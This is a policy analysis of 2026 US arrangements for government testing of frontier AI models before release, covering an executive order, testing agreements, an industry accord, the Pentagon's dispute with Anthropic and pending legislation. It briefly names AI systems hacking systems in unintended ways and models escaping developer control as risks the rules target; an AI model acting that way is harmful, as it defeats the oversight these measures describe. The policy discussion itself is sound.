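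Suppose a hypothetical developer plans to release a model to the public on 30 September, after 30 days with trusted partners, and wants to give the government the full 30 days of access before the partner stage. Partners must get the model on 31 August, so government access must begin on 1 August, 60 days before public release. In general, government access must begin G + P days before public release, where G is the number of days of government access and P is the number of days in the partner stage.

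| Government access (G) | Partner stage (P) | Start of access before public release |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| 10 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| 30 days | 10 days | 40 days |
| 30 days | Skipped | 30 days |
| 10 days | Skipped | 10 days |

If the developer skips the partner stage, there is no partner release to count back from, so the natural reading is to count back from public release.

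The calculation also assumes that nothing goes wrong. If officials find a fault on the last day and the developer takes ten days to repair it before giving the model to partners, the developer must either have started access 70 days before release or move the public release to 10 October. It could instead keep its date by making the repair during the partner stage, but partners would then receive a model with a known fault. The calculation also leaves out the time officials need to decide whether the model is covered, and the order sets no deadline for that decision.

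Some models, like Mythos Preview, may never be released publicly. For such a model, the window would run back from its release to partners. A rule based on public release would not have covered Mythos Preview, the model that alarmed Washington most.

The words "plan to release" also leave unclear whether officials keep the model, start a new 30-day period or hand it back if a developer postpones its partner release by two weeks while they are testing. A developer can't work out the window without a planned date, and if it shares that date so officials can schedule their tests, they will know when the release is delayed.

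Levi and colleagues advised developers to consider allowing for the window in their release schedules and told customers to prepare for possible delays. Thirty days is shorter than the two or three months that UK AISI had with OpenAI's products before their launches in 2025. Order 14409 does not prevent a developer from giving CAISI that much time under a separate agreement.

### The CAISI agreements

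NIST's published description of the 2024 memoranda includes no fixed number of days for access and no test for what counts as a "major" new model. Neowin's *The U.S. AI Safety Institute will have early access to new models* noted at the time that Google had no such agreement and suggested that Meta hardly needed one, because it published its Llama models openly. Open publication does give the government access, but only after release.

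The public descriptions don't list what changed when CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI under the Trump administration. The new terms may only reflect the office's shift from general safety to national security, or they may also have changed what the companies must do. Classified testing, for example, might require a developer to provide staff who hold security clearances.

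Digital Policy Alert, a policy-tracking service, writes in its summary of the May 2026 agreements, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, that developers "may" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If the agreements also use "may", a developer could comply by providing only the version meant for customers.

These agreements are broader than the order in some ways. Their published descriptions include research and testing after release, and nothing in them suggests that a model must first pass a cyber threshold. But the agreements don't appear to involve officials in choosing trusted partners. A developer with a CAISI agreement that also joins the order's framework could have two sets of terms for the same model. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror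 evaluations already under way. If it does, the two sets of terms might overlap heavily.

### What is known of the August framework

Officials finished the framework by the 1 August 2026 deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, White House staff went over it with a group of companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the companies present agreed to the arrangement, but she did not say whether anyone signed anything. The administration chose not to publish the text, so this section relies mostly on unnamed people who attended or heard about the briefings.

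Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the most detailed account, describes a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. People briefed on the framework said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If the account is accurate, the definition could be broader than the order's, because national security risks could include biological or chemical weapons as well as hacking, but it is also narrower in that it covers only closed-source models.

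A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or authorises, and customers use it remotely. The developer of an open model publishes the weights for anyone to download. The framework leaves out open models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models once they have been released.

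The exemption for open models is odd because testing before release matters more for them. A company can withdraw a closed model or add a filter, but it can't recall weights that others have copied. The best defence of the exemption applies only to Chinese companies, which make the open models that most worry Washington and were unlikely to volunteer for American testing. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for them. This doesn't explain why American developers of open models should have no clear way to submit them. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could take part.

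Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Tests of a near-final model better reflect what customers will get, since later training can change a model's abilities and safeguards. But a developer that learns of a serious fault 30 days before its partner release has little time to retrain the model. The order allows developers to approach the government about models still under development, so a company might ask early whether its model is covered and submit it much later.

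During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models", in Axios' words. It isn't clear whose employees this means, though Nolan thought it was probably the developer's. If so, this may be the most burdensome term in the framework, because developers use their new models internally and could lose some or all of that use for a month. The limit would also cover internal deployment, which Nolan called a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. If it applies only to government employees, it wouldn't burden the developer and would help protect its secrets.

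Various administration officials would conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. This could bring in more expertise, but it might also leave a developer unsure who has the authority to end the review. In these accounts, it was also unsettled who the trusted partners would be and whether they could include foreign governments.

Officials told companies they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

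### The promises of September 2026

Two sets of public promises followed within a few weeks. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay on slowing the development of the most capable models. The essay committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, who are outside testers working inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would match the commitment.

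Embedded evaluators could see a model much earlier than officials with a 30-day window, perhaps while the company was still training it. But a company that promises to admit evaluators has not committed to giving the government access. The promise's value to the public also depends on what the evaluators may inspect, whether they may publish their findings, and whether they can report a problem to officials.

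On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump posted online. The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length:

- Internal controls must monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
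- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different depth. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which might make the audits more consistent. They also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and committed to the measures whether or not they became law.

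The accord adds no regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of the accord's four layers involves giving officials a model before release.

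The accord's signatories also differ from the developers with CAISI agreements. Only Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI are in both groups. Microsoft has an agreement but did not sign the accord, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but were not among the five developers with agreements in May. Even the largest American companies, then, have not all made the same commitments.

### What the public texts do not require

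No public text obliges a developer to wait for the government's results. The 30 days in Order 14409 are for access, and the order does not require officials to finish a report in that time or the developer to read one. The published descriptions of the CAISI agreements contain no commitment to hold a model until testing is complete. The agreements provide for testing before and after release, which is compatible with launching a model during an investigation, as OpenAI did twice in 2025.

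The order also doesn't require developers to fix the problems officials find. OpenAI and Anthropic fixed many of the weaknesses that testers reported in 2025, but the public descriptions of their agreements mention only feedback and collaboration. The accord comes closest to requiring fixes, since its signatories promised to fix problems that their controls, internal teams and auditors identify. It doesn't mention problems found by CAISI or the NSA, and it doesn't make release conditional on any fix.

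Neither the order nor the accord identifies a test result that would delay or prevent a release, and the published accounts of the CAISI agreements don't mention one. A developer could give officials the full 30 days, learn that its model had alarmed them, and still release it to partners on the planned date without breaching any commitment in these public texts.

The unpublished texts may differ from the published ones. A CAISI agreement could include a promise to notify officials before launch or to answer their findings in writing. The August framework could bar a developer from giving a model to partners until the review ends. Its reported limits on employee access suggest that it contains firmer terms than the order. Accounts of the August briefings mention no duty to wait, repair or postpone, but they come from a few people describing parts of a document they could not share.

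## Does voluntary access become a permission system?

No public text requires a developer to wait for officials before releasing a model, but readers of these texts disagree about how free developers really are. Some see government access as a service and say the developer still decides when to release. Others think refusing access will become so damaging that companies will, in practice, need officials' consent. That would amount to preclearance, a rule that keeps a product off the market until a government approves it. People who fear this outcome call it an "FDA for AI", because the US Food and Drug Administration must approve new drugs before companies can sell them.

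Both views influenced Executive Order 14409, which the White House drafted, dropped and revived within a few weeks in 2026.

### How 90 days became 30

An early draft of the order would have made vetting compulsory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. By the third week of May, the draft made vetting voluntary and gave the government access to a covered model for up to 90 days. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in Politico's *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that industry officials had pushed for 14 days instead. One of their sources said the industry also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The industry partly got this, since a summary companies received on 19 May gave the NSA the final say on which models were covered.

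On 20 May the White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony the next afternoon. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as Trump's AI and crypto czar in late March, according to Fortune (2026), but still advised the president. He had helped review the order that week, and officials thought he supported it. On the night of 20 May he began to raise concerns, and the next morning he called Trump without telling the staff. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air.

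It is unclear how much of this was Sacks's doing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump in those hours, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that Musk denied killing the order. Politico's sources said another reason was that several chief executives couldn't come at such short notice. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

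He signed a revised version privately on 2 June. BGR, a Washington lobbying firm, compared it with the May draft and found only two notable differences, in the length of the window and in the Commerce Department's place in the consultation process.

| Term | May draft | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Government access | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| Participation | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Mandatory licensing or preclearance | Disclaimed | Disclaimed in the same words |
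| Final say on which models are covered | NSA director | NSA director |
| Choice of trusted partners | Developer and government together | Developer and government together |
| Commerce Department's role | Consulted through the director of NIST | Consulted through the commerce secretary, acting through NIST |

A source told Axios that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, had pushed for the language against licensing. They may have done so earlier, but that language did not result from the cancelled ceremony. Frazier and Rozenshtein quoted the same clause from a leaked draft a week before Trump signed. The delay's clear concession was shortening the window by 60 days.

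Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought the cut didn't amount to much. He wrote that Sacks "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war". But Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases.

Those 60 days matter more if the race is close. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes Sacks as saying, six days after the signing, that America was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". By his estimate, a 90-day wait would use up a third to a half of the lead, and a 30-day wait would use up a ninth to a sixth.

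Those are upper limits. If officials test a model while the developer is still running its own tests, the window may add no delay. A fixed wait also doesn't normally accumulate across models. If every American model comes out 30 days late, the lead is 30 days shorter but doesn't keep shrinking. It would keep shrinking only if each late release also delayed work on the next model, for example because the developer needed the revenue or what it learns from users.

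The shorter window also helps the testers. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that pace, if every review took the full period, testers would be reviewing about six models at a time with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window.

### The case that access is a service

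*President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House fact sheet issued with the order, says that government should "partner with innovators – not stifle them" and denies that the administration is "picking winners and losers". On this account, the government offers expertise that a developer can't easily buy, and the developer decides what to do with the results.

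There is decent evidence that government testing helps developers find and fix flaws. CAISI found two serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed, and Anthropic rebuilt some safeguards after government testers broke them. Early access also gives defenders time to patch their systems. Frazier and Rozenshtein support early access mainly for this reason, and one of them had earlier joined Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, in proposing a period for officials to "kick the tires".

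The second half rests on the order's wording and on past practice. After the signing, Sacks said the order "expressly forbids" a new licensing scheme, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). That overstates the clause, which only declines to authorise one. The article also quotes a post by the White House science office, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." Past practice, such as OpenAI's two launches during British testing in 2025, is better evidence.

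Developers have also praised the arrangement. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, told reporters in May that the company wanted to innovate "in concert with the government", according to Cai and colleagues. Anthropic, which was suing the administration at the time, called the signed order "an important step" in a post quoted in WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. I would give this praise little weight even if it came from a firm with nothing at stake, and these firms have a lot at stake.

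A better argument for this view is that, without a framework, officials would still want to see powerful models and companies would still feel obliged to show them. Access would depend on private calls and on terms that change from case to case, which Ball described as "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein add that a serious AI-enabled cyberattack would push an unprepared White House to improvise rules, which would probably be harsher. They think a modest voluntary process makes a heavy-handed one less likely.

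In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 before any framework governed such requests, which partly supports this argument. But the August framework was unpublished and did not provide the stable public rules the argument depends on, so a developer that wanted to object to a request had no text to cite.

### The case that requests harden

Sacks argued against the May draft, telling Trump that companies were already cooperating and that federal pre-release reviews would slow innovation. He also worried that a voluntary system could become mandatory in practice and that future administrations could abuse it, according to Washington Post reporting cited by The Decoder.

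Cutting the window to 30 days addresses the first argument but not the second. An agency that has a classified test, staff to run it and a habit of seeing every major model can later lengthen the window or exceed it. After the signing, Sacks conceded that "mission creep" was always a danger but said he did not believe Trump would allow an FDA for AI. That reassurance applies only while Trump is president, and Sacks had worried about his successors.

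Ball opposed the signed order for much the same reason, writing that it was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime". He also dislikes the informal alternative, so he isn't simply arguing that government should stay away. He particularly objected to secret thresholds, because most researchers have no security clearance and couldn't tell whether the model they were training was covered.

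Voluntary review could also become effectively mandatory more slowly, through negligence law, even if officials act in good faith. In a client alert about the order, under the heading "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow," the law firm Ropes & Gray argued that voluntary schemes with many participants tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". A standard of care is the level of caution a court expects when it decides whether someone was negligent. If a developer skipped the government's review and criminals then used its model to shut down a hospital, the hospital's lawyers would ask why the developer had skipped a test that all its competitors took. The developer's own lawyers would therefore tell it to take part, even if no official had threatened it.

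Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged him to make testing mandatory. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who wanted Trump to sign the order, accepted that a voluntary programme could become a template for a compulsory one. In late July, with the framework nearly finished, it was still an open question "whether it is truly voluntary after all" (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*).

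These warnings describe a risk, and most date from before anyone had used the framework. Sacks feared that reviews would slow everyone down, while Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute feared unequal treatment, or what he called the "potential weaponization" of the government's role in choosing partners. Fast reviews could satisfy Sacks and still be unfair in the way Londoño feared.

### What officials can use as leverage

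The government's most obvious leverage over developers is its purchasing. According to the Congressional Research Service, a national security memorandum Trump issued on 5 June told defence and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. This gives agencies a reason to buy more of these models, so both developers and officials have more to lose if they fall out, especially when only two or three companies have a model as good. For example, several agencies wanted Mythos Preview even after the Pentagon had labelled its maker a risk.

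The choice of trusted partners also affects a developer's customers. A bank with early access can repair its systems before its competitors can, and a software firm can build products sooner. Ropes & Gray warned that the framework might create a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the most capable models first. The order sets no deadline for agreeing on a list of partners, so an official could delay the process by answering slowly. The developer could then use its own list only by leaving the framework.

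Export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, give officials legal power independent of the order. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used them against models Anthropic had already released.

The pressure to accept a review also depends on what other developers do. If five companies all refuse, none stands out, but if four accept, customers and officials will ask the fifth what it is hiding. Each company that joins therefore increases the pressure on the rest, even though the rules haven't changed. But a company that refuses may reach the market up to 30 days before a competitor that accepts. Whether companies keep participating depends on whether the pressure to accept outweighs this head start.

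### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The best-documented use of federal purchasing power against a frontier developer began before the order. The Defense Department started using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a special usage policy. That September, it insisted on having them for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises Anthropic's court petition, in which the company says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

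The department wouldn't accept those two limits. On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth determined that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the department bar contractors from using the company's products in their department work. Anthropic challenged each determination in a different court, and the results conflict.

In August a federal judge in California struck down Anthropic's supply chain risk designation under the first law, a military procurement statute, and issued a permanent injunction against the designation. According to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*, the judge found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation".

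On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The difference lies partly in the wording. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while FASCSA covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority decided that a supplier need not have bad motives. It was enough that Anthropic trained the model and that the training could limit what the military did with it.

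The majority also deferred heavily to the secretary. It asked only whether his judgement was reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The department had skipped steps that the law requires before a designation, but the majority treated this as a harmless error. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, would have required malicious intent under this law too.

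The case is ongoing. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear it. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

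The full court had not decided by 20 November whether to take the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to do so because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the FASCSA designation stays in force, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, and the California injunction still blocks the other designation.

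On whether officials can force a developer to comply, the Anthropic case shows that they have a powerful tool and will use it against an American company that refuses them something. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling "opens the door to more aggressive moves" against contractors the government dislikes. The two courts disagree about the motive. The California judge found that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. Either finding would give a developer reason to worry about refusing officials.

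But the dispute was about how the military could use a product it was buying. Anthropic had an agreement on government testing throughout, and renegotiated it while in court with the Pentagon. The designation was not a penalty for refusing a preview, and it is unclear whether FASCSA could be used to penalize such a refusal. The majority worried that a supplier might limit a tool during military operations, and a company that declines an early test hasn't limited anything. A secretary could argue that an untested model is itself a risk, and judges who defer this much might agree, but that would extend the law.

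The designation was also a weak way to control releases. It made defiance expensive for Anthropic but gave the Pentagon no say over what the company released or when. It applies only to work for the Defense Department, and even there contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Anthropic kept its two limits, and about a month after the designation it announced Mythos Preview and chose for itself which companies would get the model.

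### Where the two views part

By autumn the administration seemed to be moving away from government review. It endorsed the White House Accord of 29 September, in which companies promised to arrange their own audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the White House "apparently went in the other direction" from its June order. One would not expect this step if voluntary access were steadily turning into a licence.

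Even so, the accord has since become firmer. On 3 December officials met the signatories and set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported. The companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A general promise gained deadlines within about ten weeks, without any new law. This is some evidence that such promises become firmer over time, although these deadlines apply to companies' controls and give officials no say over a release.

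Neither side can prove its case from the texts or from examples of cooperation. OpenAI may have agreed to stage the release of GPT-5.6 because it thought the request sensible or because it feared what would happen if it refused. Altman's memo suggests reluctance, but he doesn't say in it what he expected to happen after a refusal. If a company did refuse, the consequences would help show which view is right.

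One test would be what happens when a developer declines to submit a covered model. If access is a service, the developer should lose only the government's help. If it is becoming a permission system, problems with no formal connection to testing should follow, such as a stalled contract, a dispute over partners or an export order.

If a developer gave officials access, heard their objections and released the model anyway, and officials accepted the decision and kept treating the developer like its competitors, that would be strong evidence that the decision belongs to the company. This is a harder test than skipping a preview, because officials can more easily overlook a missed preview than a release they warned against.

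Outsiders might not learn of either case. The framework is secret, testers report to developers in confidence, and a company that quietly refused would have little reason to announce it. The reasons for any penalty would also be disputed. Anthropic's refusal was public and the penalty followed within days of the final break, but two courts with the same record still disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted.

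## The case for a legal power to stop a release

Some critics think early access gives officials too little control over releases. They argue that a developer can decline a voluntary test or ignore its result, while the public is reassured because the government has examined the model. Opponents of licensing have the opposite concern, that early access will give officials too much control.

### Access without authority

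Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. When Trump signed Executive Order 14409, Aguirre called it an important step, but said that voluntary frameworks were "not enough" and that the government needed the power "to block the release of systems that pose an unacceptable national security risk" (TAG24, *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*).

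Voluntary testing misses developers that decline to take part, and those that expect a bad result have the most reason to decline. The Congressional Research Service warned in July of gaps in coverage if major developers declined to participate, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if reviews were too short. Five leading developers had agreements with CAISI by then, so the main concerns are companies outside that group and what the five would do if a test threatened an important launch.

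Even if a developer participates in testing, the order gives officials no power to hold back a model that does badly. People who hear that the government has tested a model may still assume it passed, although no public document sets a pass mark.

This argument is sound about the law, but it has less support from experience. There is no clear public example of a developer releasing a model against officials' advice, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic fixed many of the faults that testers reported. It is also hard to establish how much false comfort a government test gives, because that depends on what people think the test means.

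### What Anthropic and OpenAI asked for

Two of the companies that would be regulated have asked for binding rules, but they want different things. On 10 June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs. He wrote that if a model fell short of high safety standards, its release should be "blocked or reversed as a threat to public safety", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He wanted the power limited to four risks, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research and development.

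Anthropic (2026) set out the details in a policy framework that month. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test their models for the four risks, publish the results, and hire an independent evaluator. The evaluator would have access to their most capable models and unredacted reports, and would publish its own review.

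Under one option in the framework, a government agency could then act if it found any of four faults:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access. Apollo Research's three days with GPT-6 Astra might well count.
- The developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

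The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the fault, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would work mainly from documents, so officials might not test the model themselves. Read literally, the fourth fault concerns models "as deployed" and the ban concerns later ones, so a dangerous model might already be public before the agency had grounds to act. This power is weaker than the one Amodei described in his essay, though Anthropic presents these as options for lawmakers to combine.

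Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI on 9 September, argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI systems' growing role in AI research "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress for common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, all limited to the few laboratories with the most capable models. He also wanted governments to agree on safety standards that would determine when development should slow or stop.

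Lehane did not say who would enforce those standards or ask for the government to have the power to block a particular model. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* lists "pre-deployment evaluation gates" among the company's requests, but the only such gate in Lehane's post is OpenAI's own, which GPT-6 Astra had to pass before wider internal use. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) had proposed making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. That would strengthen CAISI as a tester but would not by itself give it the power to block a release.

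The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Rules can also hurt competitors, a suspicion Fortune (2026) raised when OpenAI asked California in August to add to its safety law. The size thresholds would partly address this by exempting start-ups, but a company just above the threshold would still find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear than OpenAI would.

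Anthropic's position narrowed when it turned its proposal into a draft bill, which leaked in October. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could stop a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The draft no longer listed automated research as a danger, and the disaster would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

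Anthropic's draft bill would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, every other federal agency could no longer stop a model's development, release or internal use on its own authority. Anthropic had an interest in the court requirement because the Commerce Department had forced it to suspend two models in June without first asking a judge.

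Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and said Anthropic's bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. They have a point, because officials can currently improvise with export controls and other laws, and the draft would replace those with one narrow route. In Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill. Anthropic said on 20 October that it would revise the draft.

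The draft would also override some state laws. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if it passed a federal law at least as strong as the strongest measures in the company's framework. The October draft does not appear to meet that condition.

### Laws that already bind developers

None of the main laws on frontier models in Europe or the American states routinely requires a government test before release. They mostly require documents, and they differ in what officials can do after a model is released.

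The European Union's AI Act contains the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that it will. The Commission may therefore know about a model before release, but has no routine right to test the model then. Article 55 requires the developer to evaluate the model, protect it against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

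Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those are insufficient, or it needs to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself, through remote access or the source code. Under Article 93, it can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives officials the power to remove a model from the market, but they would normally use it after release.

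California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state doesn't test models, and a developer that truthfully reported an alarming capability could still release the model as long as it followed its own framework.

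Two further California bills had passed the legislature and were awaiting Newsom's decision when Lehane endorsed them on 9 September. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set registration and independence rules for AI auditors.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that both states' laws already require safety frameworks and system cards. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) treats the three states' laws as a move towards a common baseline. That baseline consists of disclosure and outside checks, and it doesn't give officials early access to a model or a veto over its release.

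### Bills before Congress

Several federal bills would go further, and a few would make a government test compulsory.

| Proposal | Government test before release | Power to stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | Yes, by the NSA | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations | Introduced in the House on 10 November 2026; in committee |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Mandatory Energy Department testing programme | Fines of at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules | Introduced in the Senate in 2025; not enacted |
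| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, by a new department | The department must approve qualifying models | Introduced in September 2026; in committee |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No; licensed private assessors | Emergency orders by the commerce secretary | Introduced in the House on 23 July 2026; referred to committees |
| Senate draft by John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz | Not settled in public | Government could block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026 |

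The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, comes closest to making the June order's scheme compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day NSA review before a model's first release or a substantial modification, with a possible 30-day extension. The review would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as cyberattacks, making it broader than the order. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

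The other compulsory schemes differ mainly in who would run the tests and what would follow. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says the Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar is much more drastic. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, temporarily halt work on some advanced models, and punish reckless violations with up to 20 years in prison.

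The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would separate testing from the power to stop a model. The largest developers would hire assessors licensed by the Commerce Department, who would report at least every six months. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, with immediate effect. But the assessment rules wouldn't require a developer to hold back a new model until an assessor had finished.

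The emergency power is new. IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, described the same two members' earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, as relying on private audits after training, with no federal veto. That draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, about ten times its reported budget.

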